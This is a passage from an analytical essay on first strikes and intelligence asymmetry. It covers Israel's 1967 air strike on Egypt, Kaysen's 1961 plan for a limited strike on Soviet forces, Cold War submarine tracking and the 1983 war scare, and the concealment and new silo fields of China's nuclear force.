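Israel encouraged Egypt to relax. It sent home 30,000 reservists, though it may have done so partly to save money. Two days before the attack, the new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told a press conference that diplomacy must have its chance. On 4 June the cabinet decided on war and announced that its ambassador was returning to Washington to continue diplomatic efforts. On the morning of the attack, Jordanian radar operators noticed an unusual number of Israeli aircraft and sent a coded warning, but the Egyptian bases were still unprepared.

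Egypt had considered striking first. Amer's plan, called Fajr (Dawn), was to bomb Israeli airfields, ports, cities and the nuclear reactor at Dimona, and then to cut off southern Israel with tanks. *Israel's 1967 First Strike against Egypt* (Mohammed 2012) dates the plan's cancellation to 25 May, when Nasser discussed it with his commanders and then met Amer alone. Two days later, the Soviet ambassador woke Nasser with a message from Washington about an alleged Egyptian and Syrian attack. If Mohammed's dates are right, this visit came too late to explain the cancellation. The historian Michael Oren gives Soviet pressure a larger role, but Kurtulus says Oren's account is the only one to report an actual Egyptian decision to attack, and finds the criticism of it convincing.

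Whoever stopped it, Fajr doesn't look like a response to fear that Egypt would lose its aircraft if it didn't use them first. Its targets suggest a general offensive, and Nasser gave up the chance to strike first while his aircraft sat in the open. The 1967 war is therefore good evidence about the temptation to strike first in the state that sees more, but it provides very little evidence about panic in the state that sees less.

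### Why Israel struck when it did

By 19 May the Israeli chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, was considering Operation Focus and was confident that it would work, but the cabinet waited more than two weeks. On 24 May Weizman, by then chief of operations, ordered an attack on Egypt without telling the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, who refused to authorise it when he found out. The government therefore did not strike at the first opportunity, even though it believed it could disarm its main enemy.

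American opposition was the main obstacle to an Israeli first strike. American officials warned against it, and Israeli ministers remembered that American pressure had forced Israel to give up its gains after the 1956 war. According to *Striking First*, the cabinet moved towards war in early June because American opposition had softened and Dayan, who favoured immediate action, had joined the government on 1 June.

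Israel had ordered a full mobilisation on 19 May, and its army depended on reservists who had left their jobs. Keeping them in uniform disrupted the economy and hurt morale. The formula for a leader's first strike initially left out any harm from waiting itself. For Israel, each extra week of waiting did such harm, which made a strike more attractive even if the chance of an Egyptian attack stayed the same.

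Israel also had reason to fear for its own air force. All but one of its air bases were within range of Arab artillery, and Eshkol thought that the side that hit the other's airfields first would decide the war in minutes. This resembles Schelling's spiral of fear. Kurtulus doubts that this fear mattered much, because Israeli fighters had concrete shelters and Israel's war plans gave little priority to capturing the ground from which Arab guns could reach the bases. Days before the war, Israel's chief military spokesman doubted that Egyptian aircraft could get through the country's defences. But Israel had left only a dozen jets at home, a risk it could accept more easily if it struck first.

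In October 1973 Israel knew more about the timing of its enemies' attack than it had in 1967, but chose not to strike first. On the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, a trusted source warned Israeli leaders that war would begin before dark. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to strike Syrian airfields and missile sites that afternoon. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, partly because some doubt remained about whether the attack would come, but mainly because she feared the American reaction. Israel was also more confident by then that it could absorb a first strike.

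### Preemption or prevention?

*Striking First* treats 1967 as the classic preemptive attack, but Kurtulus disagrees. He argues that preemption requires an acute crisis with forces on high alert, vulnerable offensive weapons on both sides, and rough parity between them. He accepts that there was parity and that forces were on high alert, but argues that the crisis had eased after 23 May, when Israel postponed military action and turned to diplomacy, and that Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable. He also says ministers worried about the long-term collapse of Israel's ability to deter its neighbours, which is a preventive motive. He calls his conclusion tentative because the cabinet's records were still secret when he wrote.

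By his definition, no leading state with a large advantage in intelligence could ever preempt, because its weapons are safe. That is awkward, since such a state might be certain that an attack was coming the next day. On the usual definition, Israel's strike was preemptive if its ministers believed that an attack was imminent.

There is good evidence that Egypt was not about to attack. It had cancelled Fajr, and its vice president was due in Washington on 7 June for talks on the Straits. American officials told Israel's foreign minister on 26 May that Egypt had no intention of attacking, and the CIA judged the Egyptian army's positions in Sinai to be defensive. Israel's cabinet nevertheless stated in its resolution that Egypt, Syria and Jordan were preparing an attack on several fronts that threatened Israel's existence. A government about to start a war has a strong motive to make such a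 claim, but ministers may also have believed it. Egyptian MiGs had flown reconnaissance missions over Israel twice in May, and because they passed over the Dimona reactor, some Israeli leaders thought an attack on it was close.

Those flights show a limit to what Israel could see. Israel knew Egypt's bases in enough detail to plan how to destroy the aircraft on them, but it could not tell from this whether Nasser meant to use those aircraft. Two brief Egyptian flights could therefore still alarm Israel, although it was the better informed side. In late May Israel told Washington that an Egyptian and Syrian attack was imminent, and Mohammed says its leaders made this up. If instead Israel had real knowledge of Fajr, its sources might also have told it that Nasser had cancelled the plan. It is hard to believe that Israel both saw Egypt's plans clearly and sincerely feared, on 5 June, that Egypt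 was about to strike.

*The Six-Day War and Israeli Self-Defense* (2012) describes the argument of Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of international law, that self-defence has to be judged on what Israel knew and reasonably concluded at the time. On that view, an honest mistake may still be lawful self-defence. Historians disagree more widely about why the war happened. Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War* gives the common view that mistakes and misperceptions led both leaders into a war that neither wanted. Azure uses Israeli state archives to question the claim that Israel sought war. Karsh (2017), in *The Six Day War*, argues that Arab rejection of a Jewish state made another war inevitable, whatever triggered it in June. That reasoning, if correct, supports prevention rather than preemption.

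On balance, the evidence suggests that Israel's motives were mixed. Its leaders expected to have to fight, thought their position was getting worse, and had a plan that worked best with surprise. These reasons could have led them to strike even if they did not believe that Egypt would attack that week.

### Intelligence, training and turnaround

The CIA attributed the strike's success mainly to standard weapons, skilful flying and excellent intelligence, helped by very weak Arab defences. It had heard that Israeli pilots flew more hours than those of any other air force. They aimed very accurately, partly because they attacked low and fairly slowly. Knowing where bombers were parked would have been much less useful without that accuracy.

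Hammel says Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in eight minutes, compared with up to several hours in other air forces, so each aircraft could fly as many as eight times a day. The first wave destroyed 47% of Egypt's warplanes, and the second raised this to 73%. Egypt knew it was under attack by the second wave, so surprise alone cannot explain the further losses, which depended on quick ground crews and on cratered runways that kept the surviving aircraft from taking off.

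Precise intelligence may not have been essential to catching aircraft on the ground. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it may have destroyed almost 4,000 Soviet aircraft in three days while losing fewer than eighty of its own. Unprotected planes were easy targets for any skilled air force that achieved surprise. Israel's intelligence probably gave it the added confidence to send almost all its aircraft, at an hour when very few Egyptian aircraft were flying.

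Israel also did not need to destroy every target. Its operation was a major success even though about 115 of Egypt's 419 warplanes were still intact after two waves. A nuclear attacker could not leave so many of its enemy's weapons intact, so the 1967 strike is weak evidence about whether a first strike could destroy a nuclear force.

After the war, many air forces built hardened shelters for their aircraft and prepared stretches of road as spare runways, which let them disperse their planes and make them harder to find. The shelters made planes harder to destroy even when an attacker knew where they were. At Ras Banas, on the Red Sea coast, two Israeli light bombers had destroyed sixteen parked Egyptian bombers with cannon fire. If those bombers had been in hardened shelters, destroying them would have taken closer to sixteen direct hits with bombs.

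## American knowledge of Soviet nuclear forces, 1960–1983

In 1961 the United States had an opportunity to strike first, somewhat like the one Israel took in 1967, but against a nuclear-armed rival. It had many more bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union, and that summer it discovered that the Soviets had very few intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A White House official sketched a raid in which a few dozen bombers would destroy most of the Soviet forces that could reach America. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs did not adopt the plan, and Kennedy never ordered an attack.

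### The end of the missile gap

For much of the 1950s, the Soviet Union knew more about American forces than the United States knew about Soviet ones. American newspapers and budget hearings described American forces openly, while the Soviet Union was a closed country whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles that no outsider could count. Moscow rejected President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies offer, which would have let each side photograph the other from the air. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed strips of Soviet territory from about 70,000 feet, until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. The flights found no large missile force but covered too little of the country to rule one out.

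Corona photographic satellites then replaced the U-2 over the Soviet Union. In August 1960 an American aircraft caught the first film capsule returned from a Corona satellite, and the film showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The early pictures were coarse and often cloudy, and American estimates of Soviet missile numbers took another year to fall.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that the agencies disagreed widely in 1960. A national estimate in June 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By 6 September the CIA thought even that was probably too high, according to a memorandum that the State Department later published. The next national estimate, dated 21 September, cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

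| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Censors still withhold most of the September estimate's discussion of its sources. Corona photographs from that summer were probably the most important source. The military writer John Gresham says the estimate also used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West and was later executed for it.

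The estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was far from complete. Analysts believed they had good coverage of just over half of the areas most likely to hold ICBMs. Two of the five confirmed or possible launch complexes were in places they had not suspected, and they allowed that a few others might already be working but undetected. This knowledge was enough to end a panic about Soviet superiority, because a few more launchers would not have changed the balance, but an attacker who wanted to destroy every launcher would have had to find those as well.

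ICBMs were also only part of the Soviet force. According to the same estimate, bombers and submarine-launched missiles made up most of the Soviet capability to attack the United States, and another 250 to 300 launchers held medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's European allies.

The Air Force did not accept the low count at the time. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, the economist Carl Kaysen, who worked in Kennedy's White House, recalled Air Force requests for perhaps as many as ten thousand missiles. Such requests gave the service a reason to prefer a high estimate of Soviet forces. American intelligence later made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, its forecasts in the 1960s tended to understate how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Satellites could photograph launch sites under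 construction, but they could not show how many sites Soviet leaders planned to build over the next five years.

### Kaysen's first-strike study

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty by December that would change the status of West Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Western forces in the city were too small to hold it. If fighting there led to general war, Kennedy had only one prepared plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. At full strength it would send some 2,300 aircraft and missiles, carrying about 3,400 nuclear weapons, against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in June that it would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

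On 27 July Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that the critical point in a European war would be to use nuclear weapons "at a crucial moment before they use them". The record in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* shows that he also asked how he could make that decision without the enemy noticing.

On 5 September, Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, proposed an alternative to SIOP-62. That attack was so large that the Soviet Union would see it coming and launch some of its weapons, whereas a small raid might arrive unnoticed. Kaysen counted 88 targets: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 forward bases through which they would fly on their way to America, and 16 aiming points at missile sites. Bombers could hit the forward bases an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. He assumed that 21 bombers could each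 hit two neighbouring targets and that 20 more could hit one each. To get these 41 bombers to their targets, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace, allowing for the loss of a quarter on the way. They would cross the border at many points, flying low to avoid radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of one another.

| | SIOP-62 at full strength | Kaysen's raid |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking force | about 2,300 aircraft and missiles | 55 bombers, then follow-on attacks |
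| Aiming points | 1,077 | 62, then 26 an hour later |
| Soviet deaths | about 108 million | 500,000 to 1 million in the first wave |
| American deaths | at least 16 million | from none to many millions, depending on what survived |

Kaysen calculated that even a few megatons reaching American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because a small number of large bombs could destroy New York and Chicago. He estimated the whole Soviet force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons, so a strike that destroyed 99% of it could still leave enough to kill millions.

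Kaysen's assumptions were also fragile. He thought there were at most eight ICBM sites, of which American forces could target only four at the time. Soviet bombers might have dispersed to other bases or taken off, and missile submarines might have been at sea. The planners of SIOP-62 expected that, on average, each aiming point had an 87% chance of at least one weapon exploding on it. If Kaysen's bombers had the same chance against each target, and the results were independent, the chance of hitting all 62 targets would be about one in 5,600. If the chance against each target were 99%, the chance of hitting all of them would be 54%.

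The raid also depended on Soviet crews being unprepared. A report Kennedy received later that month estimated that missiles would take up to three hours to launch if the crews were on routine standby and the missiles unfuelled, but only five to ten minutes if everything was ready. Kaysen imagined the raid as a response to a major defeat on the ground in Europe, and by then Soviet crews would very probably not have been on routine standby.

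Covering more targets would have made surprise harder to achieve. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, Taylor passed on, on Kennedy's behalf, a list of questions for the air force general who commanded the bombers. One question was whether adding the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe to the target list would make the first attack too big to stay hidden. Kaysen suggested leaving those missiles for a second wave, or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities.

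Kaysen also relied on that threat to deal with the weapons that survived. The United States would keep most of its force in reserve, holding Soviet cities hostage, while telling Khrushchev that it was attacking only military targets and offering terms. The plan could therefore work without a perfect disarming strike, but a government that had just lost half a million people would have to believe the attacker's message and keep enough control of its forces to act on it. Kaysen admitted that whether such incentives would work in time was a matter of speculation.

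### Why the plan went no further

General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, received the questions and met Kennedy on 20 September. Burr (2001) writes in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Power doubted the estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads and wanted to resume U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Power said that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles.

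Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied to the criticism of SIOP-62 on 11 October. He did not object to striking first, since the existing plan already included a preemptive option. He defended the plan on the grounds that American forces were still too vulnerable for much flexibility, because weapons that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. The United States had the larger force and the better intelligence, but it too was under pressure to use its weapons before it lost them, and this led it to keep the massive plan and reject the small one.

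Kaysen's study described a related danger. If a false alarm sent the bombers towards the Soviet Union and they turned back after six hours, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. Once the bombers had left, officials might therefore refuse to believe that the alarm was false. Better photographs of Soviet missile sites would not have removed this risk, because it came from the way the bombers operated.

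Some of Kaysen's colleagues objected to writing the plan because having one would make an attack easier to order. Kaysen told WGBH in 1986 that he had never thought carrying it out was a good idea, that he and his co-author Harry Rowen "weren't very confident", and that having only a plan for a huge attack might make such an attack more likely. His memory may have softened the proposal, since the study says that the United States "should be prepared to initiate general war by our own first strike".

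The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) interprets a record of a July 1961 meeting as evidence that some senior Air Force and CIA officials "apparently" believed there would be a window for a successful first strike in late 1963. Even if they did, a strike would have required Kennedy to accept the deaths of several million Americans if the plan went mostly right. He would have had to accept them over Berlin, from which the Soviet Union had not yet tried to expel Western forces.

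### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961 Khrushchev learned that the US government knew how few ICBMs he had. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of business leaders that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He did not give the Soviet missile count or its source, but said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

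Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text of Gilpatric's speech. Gilpatric later told WGBH that officials had realised by February or March that the missile gap was in America's favour, and that the speech was the culmination of an effort to make this known. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he linked the speech to Berlin and to talks with America's allies.

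Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the dates don't support the occasional claim that the speech made him back down. It is more plausible that the speech ended a bluff. Soviet secrecy had given Moscow some of the political benefit of a large missile force without the cost of building one, which it lost once the United States said publicly that it could see through the secrecy.

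Gilpatric spoke only of retaliation, but Soviet officers could work out that a force able to do so much damage after absorbing an attack could do even more by striking first. In the terms used earlier, the speech made the Soviet Union exposed and aware. If the argument about one-sided transparency is right, this should have put pressure on Moscow to fire early in a crisis. Instead, the Soviet Union looked for weapons that would be harder to dismiss, and by the following summer it was shipping missiles to Cuba.

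### Did exposure bring the missiles to Cuba?

The case for a link between Gilpatric's speech and the Cuban deployment rests on timing and on the kind of weapon Khrushchev sent. He decided on the deployment in the spring of 1962, about half a year after the speech. He had few ICBMs, and the September 1961 estimate forecast no substantial increase until 1962, probably in the second half. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could not reach America from Soviet territory but could from Cuba. Moving some there was a quick way to make up for the shortage that Gilpatric had made public.

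Khrushchev said he put nuclear missiles in Cuba mainly to defend it. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. This motive explains why he chose Cuba, but Soviet troops and an open defence treaty might have discouraged an invasion at lower risk. Historians have also suggested that he wanted a bargaining chip over Berlin.

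Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, draws on the historians Sheldon Stern and Philip Nash to argue that the American deployment of Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union, was a key reason for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. He also argues that Moscow feared an American first strike with good reason, because Kennedy's administration had "strongly considered" one over Berlin. Burr's word for the same episode, "briefly", fits the documents better than "strongly". But Soviet leaders could not read those documents, and might reasonably have assumed the worst about a rival with so many more weapons.

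That fear would have existed without Gilpatric's speech, because Khrushchev knew the size of his own arsenal and could read about the American programme to build hundreds of new missiles. The speech publicly humiliated him and meant he could no longer use bluff as a substitute for missiles. It probably made the Cuban scheme more attractive, but there is much better evidence that Soviet weakness was a cause than that its exposure was.

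In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba before all of them were ready. Cuba was close, the United States controlled the surrounding sea and air, and its pilots could fly over the launch sites repeatedly. The National Security Archive (2024) describes notes by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, of a White House briefing on 21 October. General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have carried out the attack, planned hundreds of sorties for the first day but admitted that he could not guarantee destroying every missile. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine the next day. He had other reasons to avoid an air strike, including the danger of a Soviet reply in Berlin. But Sweeney could not promise complete success even on a nearby island, and a general planning to attack the whole Soviet Union would have been much less able to promise it.

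### Tracking submarines

At sea the American advantage was more one-sided, and most of it stayed secret. Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s were noisy, and their missiles had such short range that the submarines had to cross the ocean to threaten the United States. On the way they passed lines of American microphones on the seabed, which gave their rough position. Aircraft or attack submarines then searched for the vessel and sometimes followed it for weeks. The Soviet navy could not do the same to the much quieter American submarines.

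In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the United States became good at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and that second-strike forces were more vulnerable than most scholars had thought. Their work weakens the common assumption that a submarine at sea is safe, but it does not show that a disarming strike on the Soviet Union was possible. The United States would have had to track every missile submarine at sea at the same time, sink them within minutes of one another, and destroy the submarines in port and, by the 1970s, more than a thousand missile silos. Soviet leaders could have launched the silo-based missiles on warning.

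American leaders kept the tracking secret because they feared that the Soviet navy would make its submarines quieter if it found out. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that a spy ring eventually revealed the tracking and the Soviet navy then did so. This was almost certainly the ring run by John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track Soviet submarines.

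While American tracking of Soviet submarines stayed secret, Moscow had little reason to feel pressure to use its submarines' missiles early, but Washington also gained nothing from the tracking in negotiations. Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if others might be able to duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it. Submarine tracking did not meet the second condition, because the Soviet Union could make its submarines quieter with new machinery. The American count of Soviet missiles was safer to reveal, because a state cannot easily hide a launch complex that a satellite has already photographed.

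A state can also reveal part of a secret. Green and Long's earlier essay describes how the United States let Moscow learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, while allegedly feeding Soviet spies false information about how they worked. By 1988 the CIA had found no Soviet system able to counter them. Gilpatric had similarly announced American intelligence's conclusions without mentioning satellites.

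Green and Long point out that a rival told "we can find your submarines" may not believe it, and that a demonstration that persuades the rival may also show it what to fix.

### Soviet precautions

From the 1970s the Soviet navy responded with missiles that could hit the United States from the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Missile submarines could then stay close to home, protected by minefields, aircraft, surface ships and attack submarines, in areas that Western officers called bastions. Soviet shipyards also made new submarines much quieter, although this took until the 1980s. Defending the bastions occupied much of the fleet, and the US Navy planned to send its own submarines into them in a war, but they made Soviet missiles harder to destroy without requiring anyone to launch early.

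Soviet leaders had more trouble protecting their ability to give orders. According to East German intelligence sources cited by Green and Long, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, called Canopy Wing, to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In late 1983 the United States also began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet officials feared could hit command posts within minutes.

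The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the loss of the national command, in response to this kind of fear. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later explained that leaders would switch it on in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would check whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil and whether they had lost contact with the high command. If both had happened, the crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

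Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who trusted it did not have to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if he died. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American president who had never heard of it. Green and Long make the same point about the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. If Yarynich was right, though, Perimeter could still calm Soviet leaders while it was secret, which a purely deterrent machine could not have done.

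### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union could count American missiles, but it could not tell whether an American president was about to use them. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, announced a worldwide programme to watch for preparations, called RYaN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to report signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues thought the danger exaggerated but reported the signs Moscow had asked for. Headquarters could then mistake reports prompted by its own instructions for evidence that an attack was being prepared.

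A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, now declassified, describes another part of the programme. A computer model scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power, with about 60% as the level at which Soviet leaders would feel safe. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45%. Such a model measures long-term decline, which is a reason for preventive fear, but it is of very little use for detecting an imminent attack.

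In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. The 1990 review reached a different conclusion, that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, supports the earlier judgement. Gordievsky's testimony and the aircraft alert suggest real anxiety in parts of the Soviet military and intelligence services. But there was no general Soviet mobilisation, and there is little sign that the top leaders thought they had only days to decide.

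During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft had gone on alert. His commander asked whether American forces should do the same, and Perroots advised against it. He did not know that some Soviet officers might have feared a real attack, and a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board attributed his good decision partly to luck.

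## Small nuclear arsenals that rely on concealment: China and North Korea

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons that an attacker could have found most of them and still faced terrible retaliation. China had about 120 nuclear missiles in the mid-1980s, only two of which could reach the continental United States, so it relied on its enemies not knowing where all of its missiles were. North Korea, which probably has several dozen warheads, is in a similar position today.

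In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, calls this kind of deterrence "first strike uncertainty". He uses the term for the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation after its first strike, which is 1 − π in the leader's formula. Retaliation is assured if some weapons would survive and be fired even after a surprise attack on forces at routine alert. Wu lists four ways to achieve this, none of which China had when he wrote: a very large arsenal, very quiet submarines with at least one always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, and mobile missiles that never stop moving.

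Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, thought that 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. With the earlier figures, in which the attacker loses 1,000 from retaliation and 10 from the strike itself, a 5% chance of retaliation deters only if the prize is worth less than about 63. Such a small chance is a less reliable deterrent against a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

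### Location, numbers and readiness

Hiding the location of weapons does most to deter an attack, because an attacker has to know where to aim. The concealment only has to leave the attacker unsure. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that the strikes destroyed any mobile launchers. Wu warns against applying this example to China, since American intelligence has put far more peacetime effort into finding Chinese missiles than it put into finding Iraq's.

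If a state hides how many weapons it has, an attacker cannot tell when it has found them all. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy 25 launchers but thinks there is a one in ten chance that a 26th exists. Its chance of complete success is then at most 90%. But secrecy about numbers is useful only if the weapons are hard to see. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missile numbers lost their effect once American satellites could photograph his launch sites.

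Whether a state benefits from hiding its readiness depends on how ready it is. China has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which reduces the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch but leaves the force less able to survive a surprise attack. An attacker who knew exactly how long crews needed to mount the warheads would be more tempted to strike, so China has reason to keep that time secret. A state that can fire at once has reason to reveal this, because an enemy that doesn't know about it will not be deterred by it.

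### The 1969 crisis and the hidden force

China exploded its first nuclear device on a tower in October 1964, dropped a bomb from an aircraft the following May, and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. In 1969, after fighting on the border, Soviet leaders considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to end the "Chinese threat". On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Soviet newspapers and a journalist with KGB connections also hinted publicly at nuclear war.

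Most of China's leaders left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all Chinese forces on alert, including the new missile force. It was the only such alert up to the time Wu was writing. Border talks opened within days, so the Soviet Union may have made its threats mainly to bring China to negotiate.

China's nuclear weapons seem to have played little part in Moscow's decision not to attack. China had two suitable bombers and a few medium-range missiles that could not stay fueled for long. A former Soviet intelligence officer later said that Moscow did not fear these weapons. According to Shevchenko, another Soviet commander feared that a limited strike would lead to endless guerrilla war and that an all-out attack would mean world war. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told his Soviet counterpart that China would resist "to the end", but did not mention nuclear retaliation.

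In 1969 China knew it was vulnerable, and its government responded by dispersing its leaders and raising the alert level. There is no sign that it considered firing first, but it had so few weapons it could fire that its restraint is weak evidence of how a state with a useful but vulnerable arsenal would behave.

By 1974 China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles, which could move by road but needed several trucks and about four hours of preparation. American intelligence judged that China had a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union because of concealment, mobility and hardened sites. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, had said that the United States still had some ability to disarm China.

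China's leaders had less confidence in the missiles. Political purges had disrupted the factories, and the missile force did not manage a launch without outside technicians until 1977. Every year, after its experienced soldiers left, it could not operate its missiles for about six months. It began regular combat duty only in 1984. For roughly ten years, foreign governments believed more firmly than China did that China could retaliate. Wu thinks this helped keep the peace, because foreign governments overrated China's missiles and China did not, which gave both reason to be careful.

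By 1995 China had also finished a tunnel project that had taken more than ten years. Crews could keep missiles underground during an attack and bring them out afterward to fire, or move them to camouflaged sites when the government saw signs that an enemy was preparing to strike. They could also stop and hide their launchers when a foreign satellite was due overhead. But an enemy might block the tunnel entrances, and crews could fire the missiles only from sites that engineers had surveyed in advance.

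### Was retaliation assured?

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, describe China's nuclear strategy as assured retaliation. They thought threats to China's ability to retaliate might put strong pressure on it to enlarge its force or switch to a first-use posture, in which they included launch on warning. In their policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, they nevertheless predicted only modest growth in the arsenal. They expected China to leave some ambiguity about its no-first-use pledge, which would avoid an arms race but could make nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis.

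Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees that Chinese retaliation was assured. He applied a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases.

Retaliation can remain doubtful even when some warheads would survive an attack on average. Suppose a state keeps thirty missiles in five tunnels, six in each, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and sealing each tunnel. On average three missiles survive, enough to destroy several cities. But missiles in the same tunnel are saved or lost together, so there is a 59% chance that none survives. If the thirty missiles had already moved to separate hiding places, with the same independent 90% chance against each, the chance that none survived would be about 4%. In this example,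 whether the state has enough warning to disperse its missiles matters more than how many it has.

Wu infers that China needs very little certainty to feel it can deter an attack. In a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), he attributed this to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to its leaders' preference for political control over survivability. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. His model is good evidence that China accepted uncertainty but weaker evidence that uncertainty kept China safe, because neither Moscow nor Washington had an obvious reason to start a nuclear war with China in those years.

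### New silos and faster warning

Since 2020 China has been building a force that relies less on concealment. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with the "low-200s" that the Pentagon reported in 2020. It counts 320 new silos in three desert fields, spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles and new bases for mobile missiles.

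The Pentagon's latest annual report, published in December 2025, estimates that China has a total in the low 600s of warheads and that production has slowed, but still expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. According to Liang (2026), the report also says that China has loaded missiles into about 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though China could have loaded the missiles unobserved. They can match the Pentagon's warhead count only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos.

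China can hide which of its 320 desert silos hold missiles, though not the silos themselves. If only 100 are loaded and an attacker doesn't know which, the attacker has to target all 320. At two warheads per silo, that takes 640 warheads instead of 200. China may intend to fill every silo, but even then the large number of targets would make a disarming strike harder.

A missile in a visible silo is also less vulnerable if China can launch it before an attack lands. The Pentagon thinks China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for launch on warning, and counted five Chinese early-warning satellites by early 2025. In December 2024, China test-fired several silo-based missiles in quick succession. During a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual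 evacuation. It is unclear from reports whether the missiles were nuclear.

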